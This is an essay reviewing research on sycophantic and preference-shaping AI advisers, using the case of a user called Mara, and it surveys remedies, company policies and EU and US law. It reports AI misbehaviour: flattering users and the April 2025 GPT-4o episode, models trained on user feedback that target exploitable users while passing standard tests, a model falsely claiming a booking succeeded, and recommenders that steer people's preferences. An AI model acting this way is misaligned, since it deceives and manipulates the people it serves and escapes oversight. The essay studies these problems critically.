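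Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On scales from 1 to 7, those who got the endorsing model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgment.

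These results support the first half of the budget example, in which people prefer flattery at the time, though the gap of 0.46 points equals only about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, not the 2 in the example. Some of that gap may reflect a dislike of criticism, because the study had no neutral model for comparison. It also didn't ask people for another rating a year later, so it can't confirm the second half. People also differ on how much agreement is too much. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, accepts that this depends on whether someone wants an adviser, an editor or an assistant.

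### From ratings to behaviour

Training can teach a model to flatter only if the people whose judgments developers use reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public collections of such judgments, in which people had picked the better of two or more replies. People more often preferred the more agreeable reply, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while people in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The common explanation that raters simply like flattery is therefore too broad.

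Even so, a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer, and it may pick up the rule that agreement is good. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. In a standard version of this training, the chatbot's odds of giving one kind of reply rather than another end up multiplied by

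e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the difference in reward and β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its original behaviour. Suppose it flatters people in 20% of its replies, flattery earns just 0.1 more, and β is 0.05. The odds of flattery rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the chatbot ends up flattering people 65% of the time.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and early users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off,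 but OpenAI released it anyway. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But the episode shows why asking users whether they like a model is a poor test for sycophancy, since they may like the sycophancy. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

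A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training could have much worse effects. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the models learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, a model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem.

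Attempts to prevent this behaviour only partly worked. In one setting, a model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking at all. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it gave harmful advice, the reasoning nearly always appealed to the user's wellbeing. A paternalistic justification from an assistant is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good for the user.

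The 2024 experiments involved no real users and tested models that are now old. Later evidence from real users supports part of the concern. In the study of Claude conversations, those that could distort people's beliefs or values got a higher share of thumbs up than average. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites a system trained on real users' positive reactions. The system improved in live use, but the training also pushed it toward exploiting the reward. Neither finding shows a commercial chatbot singling out gullible people.

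Personal data can increase sycophancy even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts that invited them to agree with something they should have challenged or qualified. Adding a profile of the user just before the prompt raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different person also raised it, so the effect didn't come only from facts about the user. Mara's assistant has a year of her messages, so it may be more likely to approve of her budget.

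The budget example also assumes that in a year Mara will judge the flattery by the standards she has today. She may not, since people in the conflict experiment became surer of themselves after one conversation. If a year of praise convinces her that her plans don't need checking, she may still give the flattering reply an 8.

### When the system changes the person

An induced preference shift happens when a system meant to serve a person's wants changes those wants. Suppose Mara has started writing stories in the evenings and, left alone, would still be writing in two years. An app that picks her entertainment could instead steer her towards short videos until she prefers them to writing.

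| What the app does | Where Mara ends up | Rating by her earlier self | Rating by her later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | Writing | 9 | 9 |
| Steers her | Scrolling | 3 | 9.5 |

Mara's earlier self would choose to be left alone, because she rates writing 9 and scrolling 3. Her later self will be happy if the app does leave her alone, but she will also approve of having been steered, as long as she then rates writing below the 9.5 she gives scrolling. An app trained to maximise the later rating would steer her to gain half a point, even though she would lose six points by her earlier standards. Even the half-point gain is doubtful, because the 9 and the 9.5 come from two versions of Mara who may use the scale differently.

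An app that adds up her daily ratings might steer her or leave her alone, depending on how far ahead it plans. Suppose she rates her evenings 9 if left alone, but 3 for the first 30 days of steering and 9.5 after that. Steering loses 6 points a day for 30 days, or 180 points, and then gains half a point a day, so it breaks even on day 390. The app therefore steers her if it plans two years ahead, but not if it plans only one.

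Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general account of this problem. In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning, the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state, with probability

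T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

"Maximise the reward" is then an incomplete instruction, because someone has to choose which θ to use to evaluate the reward. If the same policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, the choice of θ doesn't matter. Otherwise, deciding which policy is best requires a value judgment.

In their simplest example, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 now but at +100 once he believed them. A system rewarded with the sum of his ratings as he gives them earns more reward by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because two later ratings of +100 outweigh the first −100. Recommenders that plan for long-term engagement have roughly this objective. The objective of chatbots trained on people's comparisons of replies is closer to the person's final judgment, since raters choose after reading the replies and can be influenced by a persuasive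 one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies each one to Mara's evenings, assuming she would keep rating scrolling at 3 if the app left her alone.

| Whose judgment counts | Mara ends up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her self at each moment | Scrolling, if the app plans far enough ahead | Rewards changing her early so that she is easier to please later |
| Her final self | Scrolling | Ignores what she wanted before |
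| Her first self | Writing | Can hold her to preferences she has outgrown |
| The selves she would have become without the app | Writing | Doesn't let the app help her develop beyond them |
| Her self at each moment, but the app may not alter how her preferences develop | Writing | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Her present self, looking only one step ahead | Writing | Misses harm that appears later |
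| An ideal self whose preferences count as correct | Depends on the ideal | Somebody has to choose the ideal |
| Every self she could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the app did nothing | Writing | Often permits nothing but inaction |

A system with the one-step objective lets Mara keep writing because steering her would go badly at first, but the objective fails when the harm comes later. Clickbait attracts people immediately and reduces their trust afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing it. It would keep flattering Mara about her budget for the same reason, since flattery pleases her now and does its harm later.

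Relying on a person's initial preferences can go wrong even if they never change their mind. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and remain one, however much he came to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives can either reward undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. Their toy examples prove that none of the eight is safe in every situation, but they can't show how often each would fail in practice. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

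### Making a prediction come true

Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts instead of good feelings would not remove the problem. Sharadin points out in *Predicting and Preferring* that developers can correct a wrong prediction by changing either the prediction or the thing it predicts. A weather model can't change the weather, but a system that shows people its predictions can affect what they want. Training for accuracy alone doesn't favor either method.

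People tend to grow fonder of things they see repeatedly, so a recommender can improve its predictions by changing people's tastes as well as by learning them. Villiger imagines someone who only moderately enjoys a recommended film and pauses it several times. The streaming service could suggest a different kind of film, or it could keep suggesting similar ones until the viewer likes them.

Sharadin writes about patient preference predictors. He imagines a hospital that uses one called Happy Patient. The model predicts that a patient will prefer radiation, but the patient wants surgery. To protect the model's accuracy score, the doctor offers to show the patient pictures of surgical mishaps. Nobody would accept this from a doctor. Sharadin accepts that some influence is unavoidable, since telling people that they prefer something can make them prefer it, but he objects to shaping preferences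 to improve accuracy. He thinks ethics boards should block trials with patients until developers can show that their models have no incentive to do this.

That demand seems too strong for the original use of these predictors, because an unconscious patient can't hear the prediction. A model trained once on old records also gets no feedback on how its predictions change people. The danger is greater when developers keep retraining a model on people who have already seen its forecasts, as they might with Mara's assistant. In the earlier example, a forecast of 6 lowered her rating of a year at home from 8 to 7.4 and made the assistant look more accurate. If developers kept whichever version had the smallest errors, they could end up with the one that influenced her most.

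### Would a different reward help?

Rewarding an assistant for later ratings can discourage flattery, but many people will have stopped using the assistant by then or won't answer. If the reward in the budget example used only the rating Mara gives after a year, honesty would score 8 and flattery 5. Suppose instead that the reward is today's rating plus next year's, with a missing rating counted as 0, and that a fraction r of users reply. Then honesty scores 6 + 8r on average and flattery scores 8 + 5r, so honesty scores higher only if more than two-thirds of people reply. Developers could avoid this by averaging only the ratings they receive, but that would bias the result if disappointed users were more likely to leave.

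Many other events over a year also affect a rating, so developers need far more data to tell whether one reply helped. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour at several times, instead of a single immediate reaction. Developers could then see which behaviour a system was exploiting and adjust the reward. That should make tricks like flattery easier to detect.

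Rewarding a system for delayed outcomes doesn't solve the problem of changed preferences, and can make it worse. Mara's later self rates scrolling 9.5, so a reward based on that rating favours steering her. A longer planning period also gives the system more time to change her and benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues find no planning period that is safe in every case. A system that plans over a short period can miss the harm of clickbait, and one that plans over a long period can gain from converting Bob.

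Another remedy is to penalise induced preference shifts directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare this with a "safe" course of development, such as how preferences would shift if the recommendations were random. The further apart the two are, the larger the penalty. In a simplified form, the app would maximise

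later rating − c × (rating by her steered self − rating by her safe self)

where both selves rate whatever she ends up doing, and c sets the size of the penalty. If Mara's safe self would rate scrolling 3, steering scores 9.5 − 6.5c and leaving her alone scores 9. Any c above about 0.08 is then enough to protect her writing.

The method worked in a simulation. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, which did not happen under random recommendations. One that looked only one step ahead had the same effect to a lesser degree. On a measure that counts unwanted shifts against a recommender, the long-term planner did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still kept users engaged. However, the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much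 manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. It is also debatable which course counts as safe, because random recommendations influence people too, and without the app Mara would still have friends, advertisers and other apps affecting what she likes.

A harder problem is that legitimate learning also changes preferences. Suppose that an app gets Mara to practise the cello instead of scrolling. At first she finds scales tedious and rates an evening of practice 3, but once she can play, she rates it 9.5. These are the same numbers as for scrolling, so the penalty that protects her from scrolling also rules out the cello. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal model, in which the influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story. They note that changing people may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Keswani,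 Cousins and colleagues similarly argue in *Moral Change or Noise* that AI systems should allow for "legitimate" changes in people's moral views.

Letting the earlier self judge has the same drawback. It would protect Mara's writing but rule out the cello, and it could preserve preferences that are bad for her. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his preferences at that point may encourage those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would steer him toward keeping those beliefs. Asking him again later might not help, because by then the system would have reinforced what he says he wants.

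No rule that uses only these ratings can distinguish the cello from scrolling. An app would need information about how the change came about, such as whether Mara asked for lessons, understood how they worked and could stop. It could also ask her beforehand whether she would like to become someone who loves playing the cello, or someone who loves scrolling. She might want the first but not the second, even though she currently rates both activities 3. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could help to add such preferences about one's own preferences to their model, which has no direct way to represent them.

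Her answer would be most useful for changes she can foresee. If five years abroad would make Mara care less about living near her family, she may not know now whether she would welcome that change. An assistant that treated her uncertainty as a refusal would be biased towards keeping her at home. But if it relied on her approval afterwards, it could justify almost any change it managed to make her like.

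## Which limits could make such guidance acceptable?

One limit would be to require the app to ask Mara beforehand whether she wants to become someone who loves the cello. Researchers, developers and lawmakers have proposed several others. Each mainly addresses one kind of harm, so a system that respects one limit can still cause the harm that another is meant to prevent.

### Consent and an off switch

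Consent guards against paternalism, which by definition occurs without consent. A year ago Mara agreed to record her moods, but not to let the assistant draft a refusal on her behalf. Her consent would protect her better if she gave it separately for each degree of influence, so that she could let the assistant answer her questions without letting it set defaults for her. An off switch lets her change her mind once she has seen what the assistant does.

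People want different amounts of direction. When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who donated their chats how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. But most of them had misjudged how they used AI, so what they agree to at the start may differ from what they end up doing. One wrote that asking for help in working things out alone had "never felt like an option". A monthly report on how often Mara asks for a verdict might make her consent better informed. The donors got such a report and rated it 4.8 out of 7 on average for making them think more carefully about their use of AI, but the study didn't check whether they changed anything.

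An off switch is least effective against slow changes in the user. If a year with the assistant has convinced Mara that its judgment is better than hers, she won't want to turn it off, and turning it off wouldn't restore her earlier tastes. She also can't consent on behalf of the friends and relatives whose messages the assistant read.

### Showing the uncertainty and the reference group

Mara's assistant told her that staying would make her happier. A fuller answer would protect her from false certainty. In the earlier example of self-selected emigrants, people with her profile who stayed rated their lives 7.7 on average, and those who moved 7.6. If the assistant's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and no bias, the chance that staying is better is

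Φ(0.1 / 1.5) ≈ 53%

Mara could see from "about 53%" that the forecast hardly favours either option. The figure would still mislead her, because in that example moving would raise her satisfaction by 0.3 points. She couldn't detect the bias from the percentage, because the calculation leaves it out, but she might detect it from a description of the reference group. If she knew that the figures came from people who had chosen to move and were still abroad, she could ask how restless they had been at home and what happened to the movers who came back.

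OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls for them to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. By default, they should do this in ordinary language and give percentages only if someone asks. This default is sensible for a chatbot with no record of tested forecasts, since an invented percentage would be worse than none. It suits a system with a record of tested forecasts less well, because "I think you'd be happier at home" could mean a 53% or an 84% chance.

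OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Suppose these score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3. If the system is right 53% of the time, a confident answer scores −0.35 on average and a hedged one 0.06, barely more than no answer. If it is right 84% of the time, a confident answer scores 1.2 and a hedged one 0.68. These scores are invented, but with any scores in that order, a confident answer is worthwhile only when the system is right often enough.

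It is doubtful whether people would use the extra information. Investors who knew that a bank had an interest in their choice followed its chatbot's advice anyway. Mara might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a good forecast because it came from strangers, as most of the women in the speed-dating experiment were inclined to do.

### Letting the user choose the measure

If Mara chooses whether mood, life satisfaction or purpose matters most, the developers no longer impose their own view of a good life on her. She doesn't need to settle on exact weights. In the earlier example with all three measures, going came out ahead unless mood got more than about 59% of the weight. The assistant could show her that threshold, and she would only have to decide whether to give mood more weight than that. It should ask what she cares about before it shows her any forecasts, so that they don't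 influence her answer.

There is a strong reason for a system to ask about her aim instead of inferring it. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, the guess evidently depended a good deal on which company had built the model. Seven models had to choose whether a user wanted a fast answer, to learn something or to work the matter out alone. On the same questions, the three commercial models chose "fast answer" 49% to 58% of the time and the four open ones 0% to 8%.

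Even a measure Mara chose could have little effect on the advice if the system predicts it poorly, and most people would probably keep the default weights.

### Asking questions

Verdicts can weaken people's judgment by replacing it. Koralus proposes that AI agents act more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the important questions but lets them reach different answers from the tutor's. He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which considering any of an appropriate range of questions wouldn't change a person's judgment. Someone ordering dinner in a hurry might switch from fish to the most popular dish because a banner made them worry about missing out. If they would abandon the new choice after briefly considering what they like to eat, the banner interfered with their judgment, even though it only stated a fact.

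In Mara's case, the assistant might ask what she would do on a free Saturday abroad, or whether she would still want the job at her present salary. If she keeps reaching the same conclusion, she has more reason to trust it, and it is still her own even though a machine supplied the questions.

Koralus acknowledges that questions can manipulate too. "Have you thought about how your mother will cope?" pushes Mara towards staying while appearing to leave the choice to her. Koralus therefore requires the system itself to aim at judgments that would hold up, but nobody can verify that aim from the wording of a single question. A record of all its questions would be more informative, since a one-sided list is easier to spot. The questions also have to be limited, because considering every possible one would leave her unable to decide.

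Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour affects how much people defer to it. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 people randomly assigned to one of three chatbots for three weeks. People treated the chatbot as an oracle and asked for its verdict in 5.4% of messages to one that affirmed their views, 5.5% to one that challenged them and 4.4% to a balanced one. The differences are small, but they show that an opinionated chatbot can encourage deference even when it disagrees with people.

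The team also tried to make models give fewer verdicts. Adding a note that the user wanted to work the matter out alone reduced verdicts in all seven models, and further training had a similar effect on the four open models. The less directive answers could still contain facts, so Mara could learn how long loneliness usually lasts without being told what to do about it. But a program that scores the quality of replies rated these answers lower. The 200 people who compared answers preferred the verdicts at the time, but preferred the less directive answers for developing their own interpretation. A company that trains its models on immediate preference will therefore tend to undo this safeguard. Nobody in these tests went on to make a decision, so it's unknown whether the less directive answers lead to better decisions.

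### Declining to rank the options

When two options are on a par, any ranking is a mistake. An assistant could admit that it can't rank them, describe what each offers, and leave the decision to the person who has to commit to one. The same restraint makes sense when the options are too close to call. If the assistant declined to rank options whenever its chance of being right was below 60%, and its predictions had an error of 1.5 points, it would not rank options with a predicted difference of less than about 0.4 points.

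That rule detects when options score close together on one measure, whereas parity arises when the options serve different values. A system that flagged every such conflict would decline to advise on most big decisions, including ones where it could tell people something useful. Developers might also prefer an assistant that declines, because nobody can blame them for advice it didn't give. Mara could check for this by asking what information would change the assistant's answer.

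### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors owe loyalty to the people they serve. A similar duty for guidance systems would address hidden aims, for example by stopping the maker of Mara's assistant from taking a fee for getting her to sign. The duty would also matter if the assistant negotiated for her, because the foreign company could offer less if it learned how badly she wanted the post.

Keeping a user's secrets is technically difficult for AI agents, and instructing them to do so doesn't guarantee that they will. In one experiment in *Loyal Agents* (2026), a prompt told agents to work out what the user wanted, which information from others might be biased, and which secrets would weaken the user's position if revealed. Three models with this prompt still had leakage scores between 21 and 33, where lower is better.

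OpenAI's specification forbids a model to steer people to pursue its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. That would rule out showing Mara only the forecast for purpose to further the model's own aim of getting her to go. But companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default of presenting issues objectively. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know when this has happened, although its usage policies prohibit some forms of deception. If Mara's assistant came from such a company, her protection would depend partly on the instructions that company gave the model.

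A duty of loyalty also doesn't specify what the assistant should be loyal to. An assistant loyal to Mara's predicted happiness could, with good intentions, refuse to send her acceptance. The duty protects her from paternalism only if it requires the assistant to serve the aims she has chosen.

### Outside audits

An auditor can compare the advice Mara's assistant gives her with what it would have told someone else, which Mara can't do herself. The auditor could create test users with her profile, vary only whether an employer is paying the developer, and see whether the advice changes. They could also repeat the test after each update and compare old forecasts with how people later felt.

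The study of companion apps shows that outsiders can find manipulation this way. By contrast, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow its specification. Such tests are useful, but OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophantic update of April 2025.

An auditor can easily miss harm that affects few people. In one simulation, a model gave harmful encouragement only to the 2% of users who would reward it. If an auditor tests n random profiles, the chance of including at least one such user is

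1 − 0.98ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 150 profiles. Even then, the auditor has to recognise the bad reply.

Auditing real conversations would be more realistic, but few people want strangers to read theirs. Cheng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a program to label donors' messages, so that the donors shared only the labels. Auditors could use similar labels to check whether an assistant is encouraging more and more deference. But no audit can establish that the advice was right for Mara, because she lives only one of the two lives.

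### Training for long-term wellbeing

All these safeguards restrain a system that may still have learned to please people. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to change what it learns. They argue that every provider of language models should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Immediate approval could remain the goal for tasks such as coding and summarising, but for personal advice they want to reward later results, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals.

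They base their case on people's trust in mentors and therapists, who will sometimes tell them unwelcome things. A user could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. If Mara chose the coach, it might point out that she had asked for reassurance about the same fear four times that week.

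Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost:

- **Features of a single reply** that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it helps someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to show that these features predict real benefits.
- **A predicted outcome**, from a program that estimates early in a conversation how things will turn out. Someone still has to define a good outcome.
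- **Comparisons of whole conversations**, based on whether people later feel regret or greater clarity. This requires following people over time.

Longer-term signals are needed, for example, when someone keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic partner's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. A test that scores one reply at a time would never detect that delay.

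One objection is that measuring people's lives for weeks would invade their privacy and produce unreliable data. Anderson and colleagues accept that such measurement is difficult and ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits the effects. This is a fair defence of follow-up surveys, but they also want the mode to monitor growing distress, lost sleep and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions, which requires fairly intimate data. By Koralus's higher standard, a system that helps people think should be private enough to protect freedom of thought, and users should own and control it. A mode that ran on Mara's own phone and sent no data back to the developers could come close to meeting that standard, but they would then have no results to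 train on.

Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to switch back. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people, and want outsiders to audit those as well. These safeguards meet most of the objection for someone like Ted, who wants to stop smoking and would welcome a push. They work less well for Mara, who hasn't decided what she wants. "Coach" also sounds like the wise choice, so people may pick it without knowing what it will coach them towards, although Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for.

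Others might argue that developers could get the same result by adding buttons and reminders to existing models. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against such features. The experiments with less directive answers support this reply in part, since people's immediate preferences favoured verdicts. However, a simple prompt reduced verdicts about as much as further training did.

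The proposal also has the problems of delayed rewards, and regret is a particularly risky target because an assistant could lower it by hiding how the other option might have gone. Anderson and colleagues list several other outcomes, and they want limits on manipulation and on harm to other people. The limit on harm to others would at least require the assistant to consider Mara's parents. But they argue for building such a mode without reporting a trial of one.

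### What developers say they do

OpenAI has adopted some of these limits in its published policies. In an August 2025 statement, it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. However, it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that the product is useful. That count would be the same whether Mara returned daily because the assistant helps her or because she no longer trusts herself to decide without it.

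Under OpenAI's October 2025 specification, an outright "yes" is a violation when a user asks whether to break up with someone. The model should also act as a "firm sounding board" and avoid flattery. OpenAI adds that its released models don't yet fully follow the specification. Mara's request closely resembles the break-up example, so by this standard her assistant's one-word answer was wrong even if she would be happier at home.

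Laukkonen and colleagues describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, as emphasising reasoning about ethics over prohibiting particular actions. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, and to avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

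The disclosure test would catch a hidden fee or a silently reordered inbox, but not an assistant that openly and sincerely pressed Mara to stay. The test of endorsement on reflection is harder to apply, since people who have relied on an assistant for years may endorse that reliance because the assistant has influenced them. Both companies also leave their models to assess, during a conversation, what is good for someone, with only text as evidence.

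### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended this effect. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way.

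Because the ban requires significant harm, it permits a lot of well-meant steering. In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It concludes that the discomfort of quitting doesn't count as significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh it. By that reasoning, an assistant that secretly steered Mara towards a choice she was later glad of would probably be legal. Someone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them would find this ban too narrow.

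The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. Mara's employer therefore couldn't use a camera to work out whether she was unhappy enough to leave. The ban wouldn't cover inferring this from the wording of her e-mails, though data protection law would still apply. It doesn't cover her own assistant either, because she uses it privately and it relies on her messages and mood ratings. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mostly to simplify it and delay the rules for high-risk systems, but it didn't propose changing the wording of these bans.

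The Commission's work programme also scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026. The public consultation on the act covered manipulative interface designs, addictive features and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. Such a law could apply to the companion apps' emotional goodbyes, which may not cause enough harm to fall under the AI Act. But a proposal would still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Consumer law also mainly governs how businesses treat customers, so it may have little bearing on an assistant that sells nothing and steers people only for their own good.

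US states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to systems that simulate a human-like relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and adds protections for children, including reminders to take a break. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to a duty of loyalty, because it restricts advertising in these conversations and the use of people's messages to target ads.

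Mara's assistant asks how she feels several times a day, so New York's law might cover it if it also presents itself as a companion. She would then get regular reminders that it isn't human. She already knows this, and judging by the sycophancy experiments, the reminders would probably do little to weaken the assistant's influence. The New York and California laws don't regulate the advice itself, so an assistant could make every required disclosure and still press her to stay because its developers think a calm life is best.
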